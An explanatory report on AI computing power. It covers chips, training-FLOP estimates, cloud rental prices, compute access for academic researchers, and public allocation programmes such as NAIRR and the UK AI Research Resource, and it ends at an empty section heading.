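# Cloud computing for researchers and the danger of concentrated computing power in AI

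## Computing power, cloud services and how AI training is measured

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence. People in the field measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or single arithmetic operations. Many of those who use it, from doctoral students to OpenAI and Anthropic, rent the machines from cloud providers, companies that keep computers in data centres and let customers work on them over the internet. A university group testing an idea uses the same chips that someone would need to build an AI system that endangers others. Because of this overlap, governments have begun to count compute, ask who is renting it and restrict where it goes.

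### Chips, clusters and data centres

Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, mostly multiply and add very large tables of numbers. An AI chip is a processor built to run thousands of these calculations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium among the leading examples. Nvidia's chips are still called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they descend from graphics hardware. The H100, a Hopper chip that analysts now use as a standard unit of computing power, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had together shipped roughly 20 million AI chips.

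Manufacturers mount dozens of these chips in tall cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres high and holds 72 GPUs. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a typical rack in a data centre that does other work. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. A cluster is a set of racks with connections fast enough for all the chips to work on one task. An AI data centre is the group of buildings that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest in the world in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

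### Training and inference

A language model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values and feed the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This stage, called pretraining, produces good predictions after trillions of tokens. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that in a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant.

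Developers divide each batch of text among thousands of chips, and each chip uses its share to calculate corrections to the model's parameters. The chips must then pool their corrections before any of them can begin the next batch, which uses the updated parameters. A large model also does not fit in one chip's memory, so chips pass intermediate results to one another many times within a single step. A slow connection between any of the chips leaves expensive hardware idle.

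Training a large AI model takes so much arithmetic that developers spread the work across thousands of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A single A100 would have needed more than 6,000 years. Developers could in principle use fewer chips and wait longer, but chips and training methods improve every year, so a run lasting several years would lose to one that started later on better hardware. Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing.

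Inference, which means running a finished model, is less demanding than training. The model makes one pass through its parameters to produce each token and doesn't update them. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the parameters and some working memory. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model (anyone can download it), has 405 billion parameters, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight H100s can run it, since each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 640. Copies don't need to exchange data with each other, so they can run on different continents.

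Inference takes a lot of compute because companies run so many copies of a model. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Over that year, inference took about half of its compute and research and development took the other half. Final training runs are only part of research and development, and Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Much the same hardware can do all of these jobs, so a company that finishes a training run can use the cluster to run thousands of copies of the trained model.

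### What a cloud provider sells

At their release price, a thousand H100 chips would cost $34 million, not including servers, a building or electricity. They would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trained on it. A research group that needs a thousand chips for one month has little reason to buy them.

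The group can instead rent computing power in several forms. The simplest is direct access to chips, which the industry calls "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). The customer controls machines in the provider's data centre remotely, installs its own software and trains or runs whatever it likes. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, point out that the customer never possesses the hardware. The provider supplies computing power continuously and can cut it off at any time. It also knows how much each customer uses, because it needs that information for billing.

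A managed platform adds a layer of software to the computing hardware. The customer supplies data and code, and this software finds free chips, spreads the job across them, restarts it when a machine fails and stores the results. This suits a group that can't spare an engineer to run a cluster, though it gives the group less control over how the job runs.

The customer can also pay to use a finished model. The customer's program sends a request to the model over the internet, through an interface called an API, and gets an answer, usually at a price per token. This is enough for a psychologist who wants to compare a chatbot's answers with those of human subjects, but someone who wants to train a model from scratch, or to look at the numbers inside one while it works, needs bare chips or a managed platform.

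Cloud services differ in how much the seller can see of a customer's work. A company that sells access to a finished model receives every request and can refuse it. A provider that rents out bare chips knows how many a customer has and for how long, but normally knows much less about what the chips are computing.

### Counting the arithmetic

The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it took, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Chip counts are a poor measure because chips differ in speed and runs differ in length. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the institute's database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and makes no allowance for precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers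 therefore counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although it takes fewer resources to perform.

If a developer has published the size of the model and of its training data, the total follows from them:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4. A token that the developer uses twice counts twice. If a model sends each token through only some of its parameters, the formula includes only those parameters. For Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. The formula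 fits pretraining best. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates a lot of text, and the factor of 6 does not include that computation.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time in seconds

The share of peak performance matters because chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI says this share is typically 30 to 50% for large runs. It prefers to count operations when it can, since the hardware method usually involves guessing the share.

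At 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. By the parameter formula, that is enough to train a model of 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cites Nvidia's specification of 1,979 trillion operations per second per chip on 8-bit numbers. Doubling the precision roughly halves the speed, so each chip's peak at 16 bits is about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that peak, the thousand chips together perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second for 2.6 million seconds. They draw about 1.4 megawatts during the month by Epoch AI's method for estimating power, which adds the servers and cooling to the 700 watts each chip uses.

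*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article in Italian translation, gives the number of additions and multiplications that went into successive OpenAI models. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate of about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10^26) for the newest of them, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This is the highest estimate for any model in Epoch AI's database. The last column of the table shows how long the thousand H100s in the example would take to do the same amount of arithmetic.

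| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 45 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 | 3.5 hours |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 75 days |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 75 years |

A month on a thousand H100s, a large order by university standards, provides about 40% of the computation used to train the model that became ChatGPT, and roughly a thousandth of that used for GPT-6 Astra. A developer would need some 300,000 H100s to match Astra in three months. Josh You of Epoch AI similarly told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and likely more.

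### How far to trust the figures

These numbers are less exact than they look. Developers of leading models seldom publish the details needed for either formula, so outsiders fill the gaps with leaks, interviews and the known size of data centres. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how certain they are. It expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate nine times in ten, within a factor of 10 for a "likely" one, and within a factor of 31 for a "speculative" one. It cites GPT-4, probably the most quoted training run, as an example of an estimate based on second-hand reports. Where even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

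About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no figure for training compute, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. GPT-6 Astra had the largest known training run, but someone may have done a larger one without disclosing it.

A larger training run does not always produce a better model, either. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, thought that Anthropic's very strongest models had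 probably used more. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Some 30,000 H100s could complete it in three months, and a large provider has many times that number.

### One market, very different customers

A doctoral student who rents eight H100s for a weekend gets about 5 × 10^20 FLOP at the same 40% utilization. That is about thirty times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018, and less than a millionth of what it used for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic are customers in the same market as the student. They own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Heim and Egan attribute the trend towards renting to the upfront cost of building and maintaining large data centres, which is as much an obstacle for a newcomer with bad intentions as for anyone else.

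The rental market that serves the student could therefore also serve someone building a dangerous system. To the provider, their orders differ mainly in size and duration, and McCandlish's figures suggest that a highly capable model may need a smaller order than outsiders had assumed. Limiting how much anyone can rent would hurt the student first, but leaving the market alone means trusting that nobody will use it to build something dangerous, or that somebody will notice in time if they do.

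## How rented computing power lets academics run large experiments

The most useful measure of a researcher's access to computing power is which experiments it allows. Anyone with a paid account can query a closed model, whose parameters the company keeps private. A researcher with a desktop computer and one good graphics card can run a small open-weight model, and can inspect and change the numbers inside it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new data, takes more memory. Pretraining a model from scratch takes far more chips and time, but researchers usually need it to find out how a change in a model's design or training data affects the result.

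Wrong explanations can survive for years when nobody runs the experiments that would test them. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, in *$100K or 100 Days*. Researchers at first credited CLIP's success to its training objective, and three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective deserved less of the credit. In April 2024 the team surveyed 50 academic AI researchers. Between 70 and 80% used their chips for fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. Only 17% pretrained language or vision models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could.

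### Four routes to a result

The simplest option is a desktop computer. One professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, just a desktop with four RTX 3090s, gaming cards that cost $1,300 each at the time. Researchers don't have to queue for such a machine, but it is slow. The team timed a few training steps of nine well-known models on various chips and used the results to estimate how long full training would take. Pythia-1B, a research language model with a billion parameters, would take more than 100 days on a $4,000 machine with two 3090s, and 8 days on a $130,000 machine with four H100s. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take over 19 years on the two 3090s, and no single chip in the test could train it.

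Most academics who need more computing power use a campus cluster. The typical survey respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and those with better access could use 8 to 16. Waits for a free slot ran to two or three days, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41% of respondents, the cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

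Campus chips are very cheap for the people who use them. The University of Florida charges its research groups $260 to use a GPU for a year, or about three cents an hour, according to a 2025 study of high-performance computing by Shu, Chen and colleagues, *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*. The university can charge so little because it pays for electricity, cooling and staff centrally. A group can also borrow idle chips beyond its own share, at low priority. Florida is unusually well equipped, though. Its system has 1,552 GPUs, according to Wise's *Building University Technological Infrastructure to Support AI*, a guide the university published in January 2026. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per thousand active users at Australian universities that run research clusters.

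A commercial cloud offers much larger clusters. According to Amazon's manual *Capacity Blocks for ML*, an AWS customer can reserve up to 64 servers (512 H100s) in one block, and up to four times as many across several blocks. A reservation can start within half an hour or be made up to eight weeks ahead if chips are available, but early in 2026 they often weren't. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in which capacity without a reservation had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had some would not give it up.

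Renting is also expensive for anyone who needs chips all the time. Wise estimates that a campus system in use around the clock costs a third to a half as much as the equivalent cloud service. Florida has an interest in that conclusion, but Khandelwal and colleagues found much the same. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, excluding power and staff, and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Renting is cheaper for short bursts of work. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls cloud computing attractive for these but prohibitively expensive for leading-edge research in general. In practice, few academics rent. In Khandelwal's survey, 85% had no cloud budget.

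Few experiments are technically impossible to run in the cloud. Patient records and other restricted data are harder to handle, because the university stays responsible for most of the legal safeguards (roughly two thirds, by Wise's estimate) even when someone else owns the machines.

Paying to use a closed model requires no chips and hardly any waiting, and it is the only way for an outsider to study the strongest models. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* reports that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy have begun to arrange this access directly through grants. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to frontier AI, lists researcher programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. But researchers cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model with one thing changed, and if the company alters or withdraws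 the model, nobody can repeat the experiment. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 conference papers on large general-purpose models and found that Meta's open-weight Llama models, not OpenAI's GPT models, came up most often. The limits on studying closed models may be part of the reason. Only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pretraining.

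### What a training run costs

Training a language model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of text takes 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, by the parameter formula. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 4,100 chip-hours. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 413,000 chip-hours.

The larger model costs a hundred times as much to train because it has ten times the parameters, which makes each token ten times as expensive to process, and it trains on ten times as many tokens. Training it on the original 140 billion tokens would cost only ten times as much as the small run, but would waste money. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute does best to increase model size and text in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter, which is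 the ratio in both examples. A group with ten times the budget of the small run would therefore do best to train a model of about 22 billion parameters on about 440 billion tokens.

The price of renting an H100 chip depends heavily on the seller and the terms. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied market rate of $2.95 per chip-hour on 28 November. Amazon charges $5.97 for reserved chips, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). In July, Google charged about $11.06 without a reservation, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

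| Terms | Price per H100-hour | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate, November 2026 | $2.95 | $12,000 | $1.2 million |
| Amazon, reserved | $5.97 | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| Google, on demand | $11.06 | $46,000 | $4.6 million |

An ordinary research grant can cover the smaller run but not the larger one, even though the larger run uses only about 1/1,600 of the estimated compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

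Advertised prices for renting an H100 chip overstate what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices also change a lot, and lately they have risen, which is odd for a chip that came out in 2022. They rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, which the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes to a shortage of newer chips.

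This makes budgeting hard. A reserved H100 cost $3.93 an hour in March 2025, according to a worked example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. A group that based its grant application on that price would have asked for about $16,000 for the small run and would now be about $8,000 short.

The assumption of 40% utilisation seems reasonable, and even cautious for a single server. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training Pythia-6.9B on eight H100s takes 32 days, or about 6,100 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, training on the model's roughly 300 billion tokens would take 8,700 chip-hours, so their setup evidently reached about 57%. Runs across many servers lose more time to communication.

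But an experiment usually takes more than one training run. A group that wants to compare three recipes for training data at the 7-billion-parameter scale, and trains each model twice to see how much of the difference is chance, needs six runs, which cost about $73,000 at the market rate. Pilot runs and failed runs add to that cost. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published number of GPUs with the number the first author reported to them. In 46% of these cases, the author reported using more GPUs than the paper listed, and survey respondents explained that some of the work was never published.

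### One experiment from start to finish

Cloud providers limit how many AI servers an account can run, so a university group new to Amazon's cloud would normally have to request a higher quota and wait for an answer before training the 7-billion-parameter model. The group can avoid this by reserving machines, because AWS does not count reserved machines towards the on-demand limit.

Eight servers hold 64 H100s, which would take about 65 hours to do the computation at 40% utilisation. The group would be wise to book four days. This costs $36,700, about 50% more than the computation alone, and Amazon charges the group when it books. The group can't cancel or reschedule the reservation.

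The group therefore has to do as much as possible before the rental starts. Once converted into tokens, the training text takes up between 280 and 560 gigabytes, depending on the format. It should already be in the provider's storage on the first morning, because 64 chips waiting for a file cost $382 an hour. The group also tests its code beforehand on a few campus chips, which can save it more than any other preparation.

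With default settings, training Pythia-1B would take 41 days on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days on the same chips without changing the resulting model. A group that rents chips and doesn't optimize its training could therefore pay about twice as much for its run. Part of the speedup came from software that translates the model's code into faster instructions for the chip. Another part came from methods that save memory, for example by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. In many cases these methods sped up training by as much as 71%, although they are expected to slow it down, because the chips could use the free memory to process more text at a time. The best combination was different for each model and chip, and the team spent about 2,000 GPU-hours testing nearly 3,000 configurations. It has published the code, so other groups don't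 have to repeat all of these tests.

The main worry during the run is a breakdown, because the chips work in step and one faulty chip stops the other 63. The training program therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume. For a model of this size, a checkpoint typically takes about 84 gigabytes, since the program stores two running averages along with each parameter. If the group saves one every hour, a breakdown loses half an hour's work on average, worth about $190, plus the time it takes to notice the failure and restart. That delay can be the larger loss if the failure happens overnight, while the only person who understands the code is asleep. AWS sends a warning and starts to shut the machines down 30 minutes before the reservation ends. A run that hasn't finished by then has to wait for another reservation, at whatever the price is then.

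Getting the results out is cheap by comparison. The large clouds charge for data that leaves their network. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*, a page from a company that itself sells computing power, lists fees from $0.08, presumably per gigabyte, since clouds usually bill that way. At that rate, the finished model, which takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, costs about a dollar to download. A group that studies how abilities emerge during training will want all 65 hourly checkpoints, which total 5.5 terabytes and cost about $440 to download, plus storage fees for every month they stay in the cloud. Researchers can test the finished model on campus, where it fits on a single 24-gigabyte gaming card.

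None of this is very difficult for an experienced engineer, but many groups don't have one. Wise describes a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health that had to process data on 400 brains. The computing was projected to take three years, but research software engineers (programmers who work alongside scientists) cut that to just over five weeks, a far larger reduction than any discount on chips offers. A rented cluster also needs somebody to configure it, install software and monitor spending. In universities that person is often a doctoral student who will leave, and *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* notes that academic software and models often stop working when their creators move on.

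### Large runs outside the big companies

A few academic and non-profit teams have gone well beyond this scale on chips they don't own. In March 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released OLMo 2 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The institute trained it on about 6 trillion tokens, using a Google cloud cluster of 160 servers with eight H100s each. The run took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter formula, and would cost about $2.4 million at the current market rate.

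Training OLMo 2 32B took less than half of the compute estimated for GPT-3.5, but the Allen Institute for AI reported that it did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. The institute also published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which OpenAI has never done for either of those models. Other researchers can therefore check whether an answer can be traced to a particular text in the training data.

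Marin, an open project that started at Stanford University, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 2025 on Google's own AI chips, which it used through the company's free research programme. Training on 12.7 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter example above. At 1,600 tokens per parameter, the run used far more compute than was needed to reach its level of performance, but a small model is easier for others to use afterwards. Marin's model outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 standard tests.

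The Marin team works in public and documents its failures, and these records may be more useful to other researchers than the project's scores. In a later run with 32 billion parameters, the model's error repeatedly spiked, and the team fixed this by changing the architecture partway through training. Companies run into the same problems but mostly don't publish their solutions.

Both projects needed many closely connected chips. Reinforcement learning depends less on close connections, because separate machines can share the work of generating text. Shu and colleagues describe INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers did this stage of training on a loose collection of machines with slow connections, some of which used consumer graphics cards. They suggest that universities could pool their idle GPUs in the same way. However, many campus firewalls block the steady outside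 traffic that such a run requires.

### How scarce is academic computing power?

The most often quoted figures, four GPUs per researcher and 85% without a cloud budget, come from Khandelwal's survey of 50 people. The team recruited respondents over three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and people who were short of GPUs may have been more likely to respond. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still uses the same two figures to describe academic AI.

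Shu and colleagues compared the computing systems of more than 50 US research universities with those of national laboratories and large companies. From 2020 to 2025, university capacity grew by 17.8% a year, against about 43% at the Department of Energy's laboratories and 78% in industry. Over those five years, university capacity slightly more than doubled, while industrial capacity grew about eighteenfold. Some of the gap may come from how manufacturers state speeds. The survey's industrial examples include machines rated on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which chips perform much faster than the 64-bit arithmetic used for the usual supercomputer rankings. The survey also leaves out cloud credits, so a university that rents computing power instead of buying it appears to have no growth. These differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

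Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, seem to contradict this. They listed some 31,000 AI researchers in the United States, mostly people who had published at leading conferences, and received 123 partial survey responses and 410 complete ones, of which 274 came from academia and 120 from industry. They asked respondents how many GPU-hours their most compute-intensive project of the past five years had used. Among the 332 who could say, those in industry did not report significantly more than the academics.

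Both findings can be true, because Shu's team added up the machines that institutions own, while Gelles' team asked individuals about a project. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers (about half, in OpenAI's case) and others for a few enormous training runs. A survey with 120 people from industry will reach few, if any, of the people who work on those runs. The ordinary industry researcher who fine-tunes a model on eight GPUs uses computing power much as an academic does.

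GPU-hours are also an imprecise measure, because an hour on an H100 counts the same as an hour on a gaming card, though the H100 does about fourteen times as much arithmetic. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower chips. They also collected the answers in broad bands, one of which ran from 50,001 to 500,000 hours, so one project could use nine times as many hours as another and still fall in the same band. They collected the answers in the spring and summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out and companies began to buy chips on the present scale, so it would be a mistake to cite the result as a description of 2026.

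Newer work suggests a similar median but a very different upper range. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors, mainly academics, and also extracted data from published papers. The median paper used four GPUs. GPU counts did not clearly separate academia from industry, but industry dominated the upper range of arithmetic speed. The data have large gaps because only about one paper in six gave its GPU count.

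Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They identified both the type and the number of GPUs for 5,360 of them. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers with a known count used nine or more GPUs. The median setup that year had the speed of four A100s, nearly fourteen times the 2020 median. This increase is much faster than the growth in university hardware would suggest. Authors from industry account for part of the increase, and the 2020 median is uncertain because so few papers gave full details that year. But researchers have also been moving to newer chips, and a university can buy GPUs for its AI groups while its total capacity grows slowly.

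More hardware was associated with surprisingly little extra influence. The top fifth of papers by GPU power accounted for 84 to 90% of all reported GPU power but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Ten times as much hardware went with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. This is somewhat reassuring for a student with four GPUs, but the study covers only existing papers, so it misses experiments that nobody could afford to run.

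Researchers adapt their projects to the compute they have. "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things," one respondent told Gelles and colleagues. Asked how they would spend a doubled budget, 52% of that survey's respondents said they would first hire people, and only about a fifth would buy compute. Yet 76% had revised a project at least sometimes because they lacked compute, and the academics who already used the most were the most worried. The shortage seems to be mild for most academic AI research but severe for the minority who want to pretrain models or study them at scale. Outsiders would need that minority's work to check what companies say about their own models.

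Its severity also depends on the university. Allen and Taufer report that the best-funded tenth of US computing departments with doctoral programmes each spent at least $45.5 million on research in the latest survey year, up from $28.5 million the year before, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Shared national machines have not closed this gap. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on those machines.

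## Public and donated computing programmes for researchers

Researchers who can't afford to rent chips can apply for free computing time through programmes run by governments, foundations and companies. These programmes award allocations, which give a research project a set number of chip-hours or amount of cloud credit to use before a fixed date. The researcher usually gets no money and never owns the hardware.

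### How a project gets its hours

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers, mainly Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. The programme publishes detailed rules, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, handles most applications.

Newcomers start with the Gateway route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. It offers researchers in British universities, companies and other organisations up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. According to the UK government, the work must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. At the November market rate for H100s, 10,000 hours are worth about $29,500. A group could train the 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section twice and have some hours left over. However, UKRI provides no cash, so a group cannot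 use the award to hire an engineer.

Bigger awards depend on a record of using smaller ones. For its Innovator route, UKRI expected applicants to have used an earlier AIRR award. It treated the first month of any other project as a trial, and held back the full allocation until the team showed that its plan was feasible and could scale. StartupMag, a business news site, says that using at least 10,000 GPU-hours in that month would be an example of sufficient proof. That is equivalent to running about 14 chips continuously for the month, a large increase for researchers used to sharing four.

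UKRI also used this route to try out distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This reduces the need for outside reviewers, but it means applicants judge their competitors.

The largest awards come through AI Open Access. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists allocations of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months. The maximum award is enough to run 160 chips continuously for a year, which would cost about $4.1 million at the market rate. At 40% utilisation, it would provide 2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the Allen Institute used to train OLMo 2 32B and about three quarters of the estimated training compute for GPT-3.5. Few projects can receive that much, because the UK government set aside up to 8 million GPU-hours for the whole call, enough for only five awards of that size. Usage quotas also prevent a team from saving all its hours for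 the last two weeks.

These rules leave a gap for mid-sized projects. The comparison of three training recipes described earlier needs six runs, or about 24,600 chip-hours, which is more than twice the Gateway limit and less than half the Open Access minimum. A third route offers 20,000 hours, but only to small and medium-sized organisations, and the Innovator round that might have suited the group closed in January 2026. AI Open Access is also meant for priority areas such as materials, nuclear fusion and medical research. Researchers who study language models for their own sake would have to argue that their work counts as AI-driven scientific discovery.

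American programmes work in a similar way. Georgia Tech opened a supercomputer called Nexus to researchers across the country in October 2026, with $20 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). At least 90% of its capacity goes to projects chosen by peer review, according to Georgia Tech (2026). ACCESS, an NSF-funded programme that coordinates awards of computing time, requires little more than an abstract for its smallest allocations, and graduate students can apply for these themselves. The largest requests need a full proposal, which a panel reviews. Researchers who use such programmes are typically expected to submit a report at the end and acknowledge the programme in any publication.

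This paperwork also matters for safety, because the programme learns who is on the team, what they plan to compute and why before a project starts. A company renting out bare chips often doesn't know this.

### The National AI Research Resource

The main American programme for AI researchers is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress ordered a plan for it in 2020, and the NAIRR Task Force (2023) named AI auditing, testing and safety among the fields that would gain from wider access. The plan called for $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF began a pilot in January 2024 with far less money, relying on existing federal computers and donations from companies.

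The NSF reports that the pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, probably higher because it includes people who used the resources for teaching. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly 31,000 AI researchers Gelles and colleagues listed in the United States, especially since the pilot also serves biologists, physicists and others who use AI as a tool.

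The NSF counts 13 other federal agencies and 28 non-government partners as contributors. At the launch, Nvidia valued its contribution at $30 million and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits to use its models in research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

It is hard to turn such promises into a percentage of the pilot's computing power. Part of Nvidia's gift was software, the federal machines also serve other programmes, and each donor values its gift at its own prices. Donors' dollar figures probably overstate what researchers receive. At the $11.06 an hour that Google charged for an H100 without a reservation in July 2026, $20 million in credits would buy 1.8 million chip-hours. The same sum in cash would buy 6.8 million at the November market rate.

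Concern about dependence on these companies predates the pilot. In 2021 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objected that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the firms that already dominated AI. A public programme would pay or thank them for training a generation of researchers on their products. A team that needs credits from OpenAI to study OpenAI's models has a more direct conflict of interest.

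To address part of this problem, the task force recommended a mix of public machines and several commercial providers, so that no single company could dictate terms to the programme. The NSF argues, more practically, that neither government nor the private sector can fill the gap alone. That was fair, given the money Congress had provided. Without the companies, the pilot would have been smaller and would have given outsiders no access to the strongest closed models. But having several donors protects researchers only if the donors offer similar things, and only OpenAI can give access to OpenAI's models.

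The NSF is now trying to make the pilot permanent. In September 2026 it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch, the centre will coordinate the companies, agencies and universities that supply resources, build a single national portal, and offer training and technical help. It will also run a user forum and look for obstacles that keep researchers from using these resources.

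The $7 million a year is for staff and software, not chips. It should still help, because a group that has never used a supercomputer must now choose among many machines with different processors, software and queues, and the previous section's evidence suggests that expert help can save more time than extra hardware. But better service will also attract more applicants, and the operations centre has no large new supply of computing power to offer them.

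Regional programmes may provide some new supply. In August 2026 the NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, partnerships in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists expand access to computing power and train people to use it. The entire sum would buy about 2,900 H100s at their release price, with nothing left for servers, buildings, electricity or training, so the hubs will depend heavily on what the partners add. A region with a rich state government or wealthy donors can add more, and it may well have better-equipped universities already.

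### The UK AI Research Resource and its evaluation

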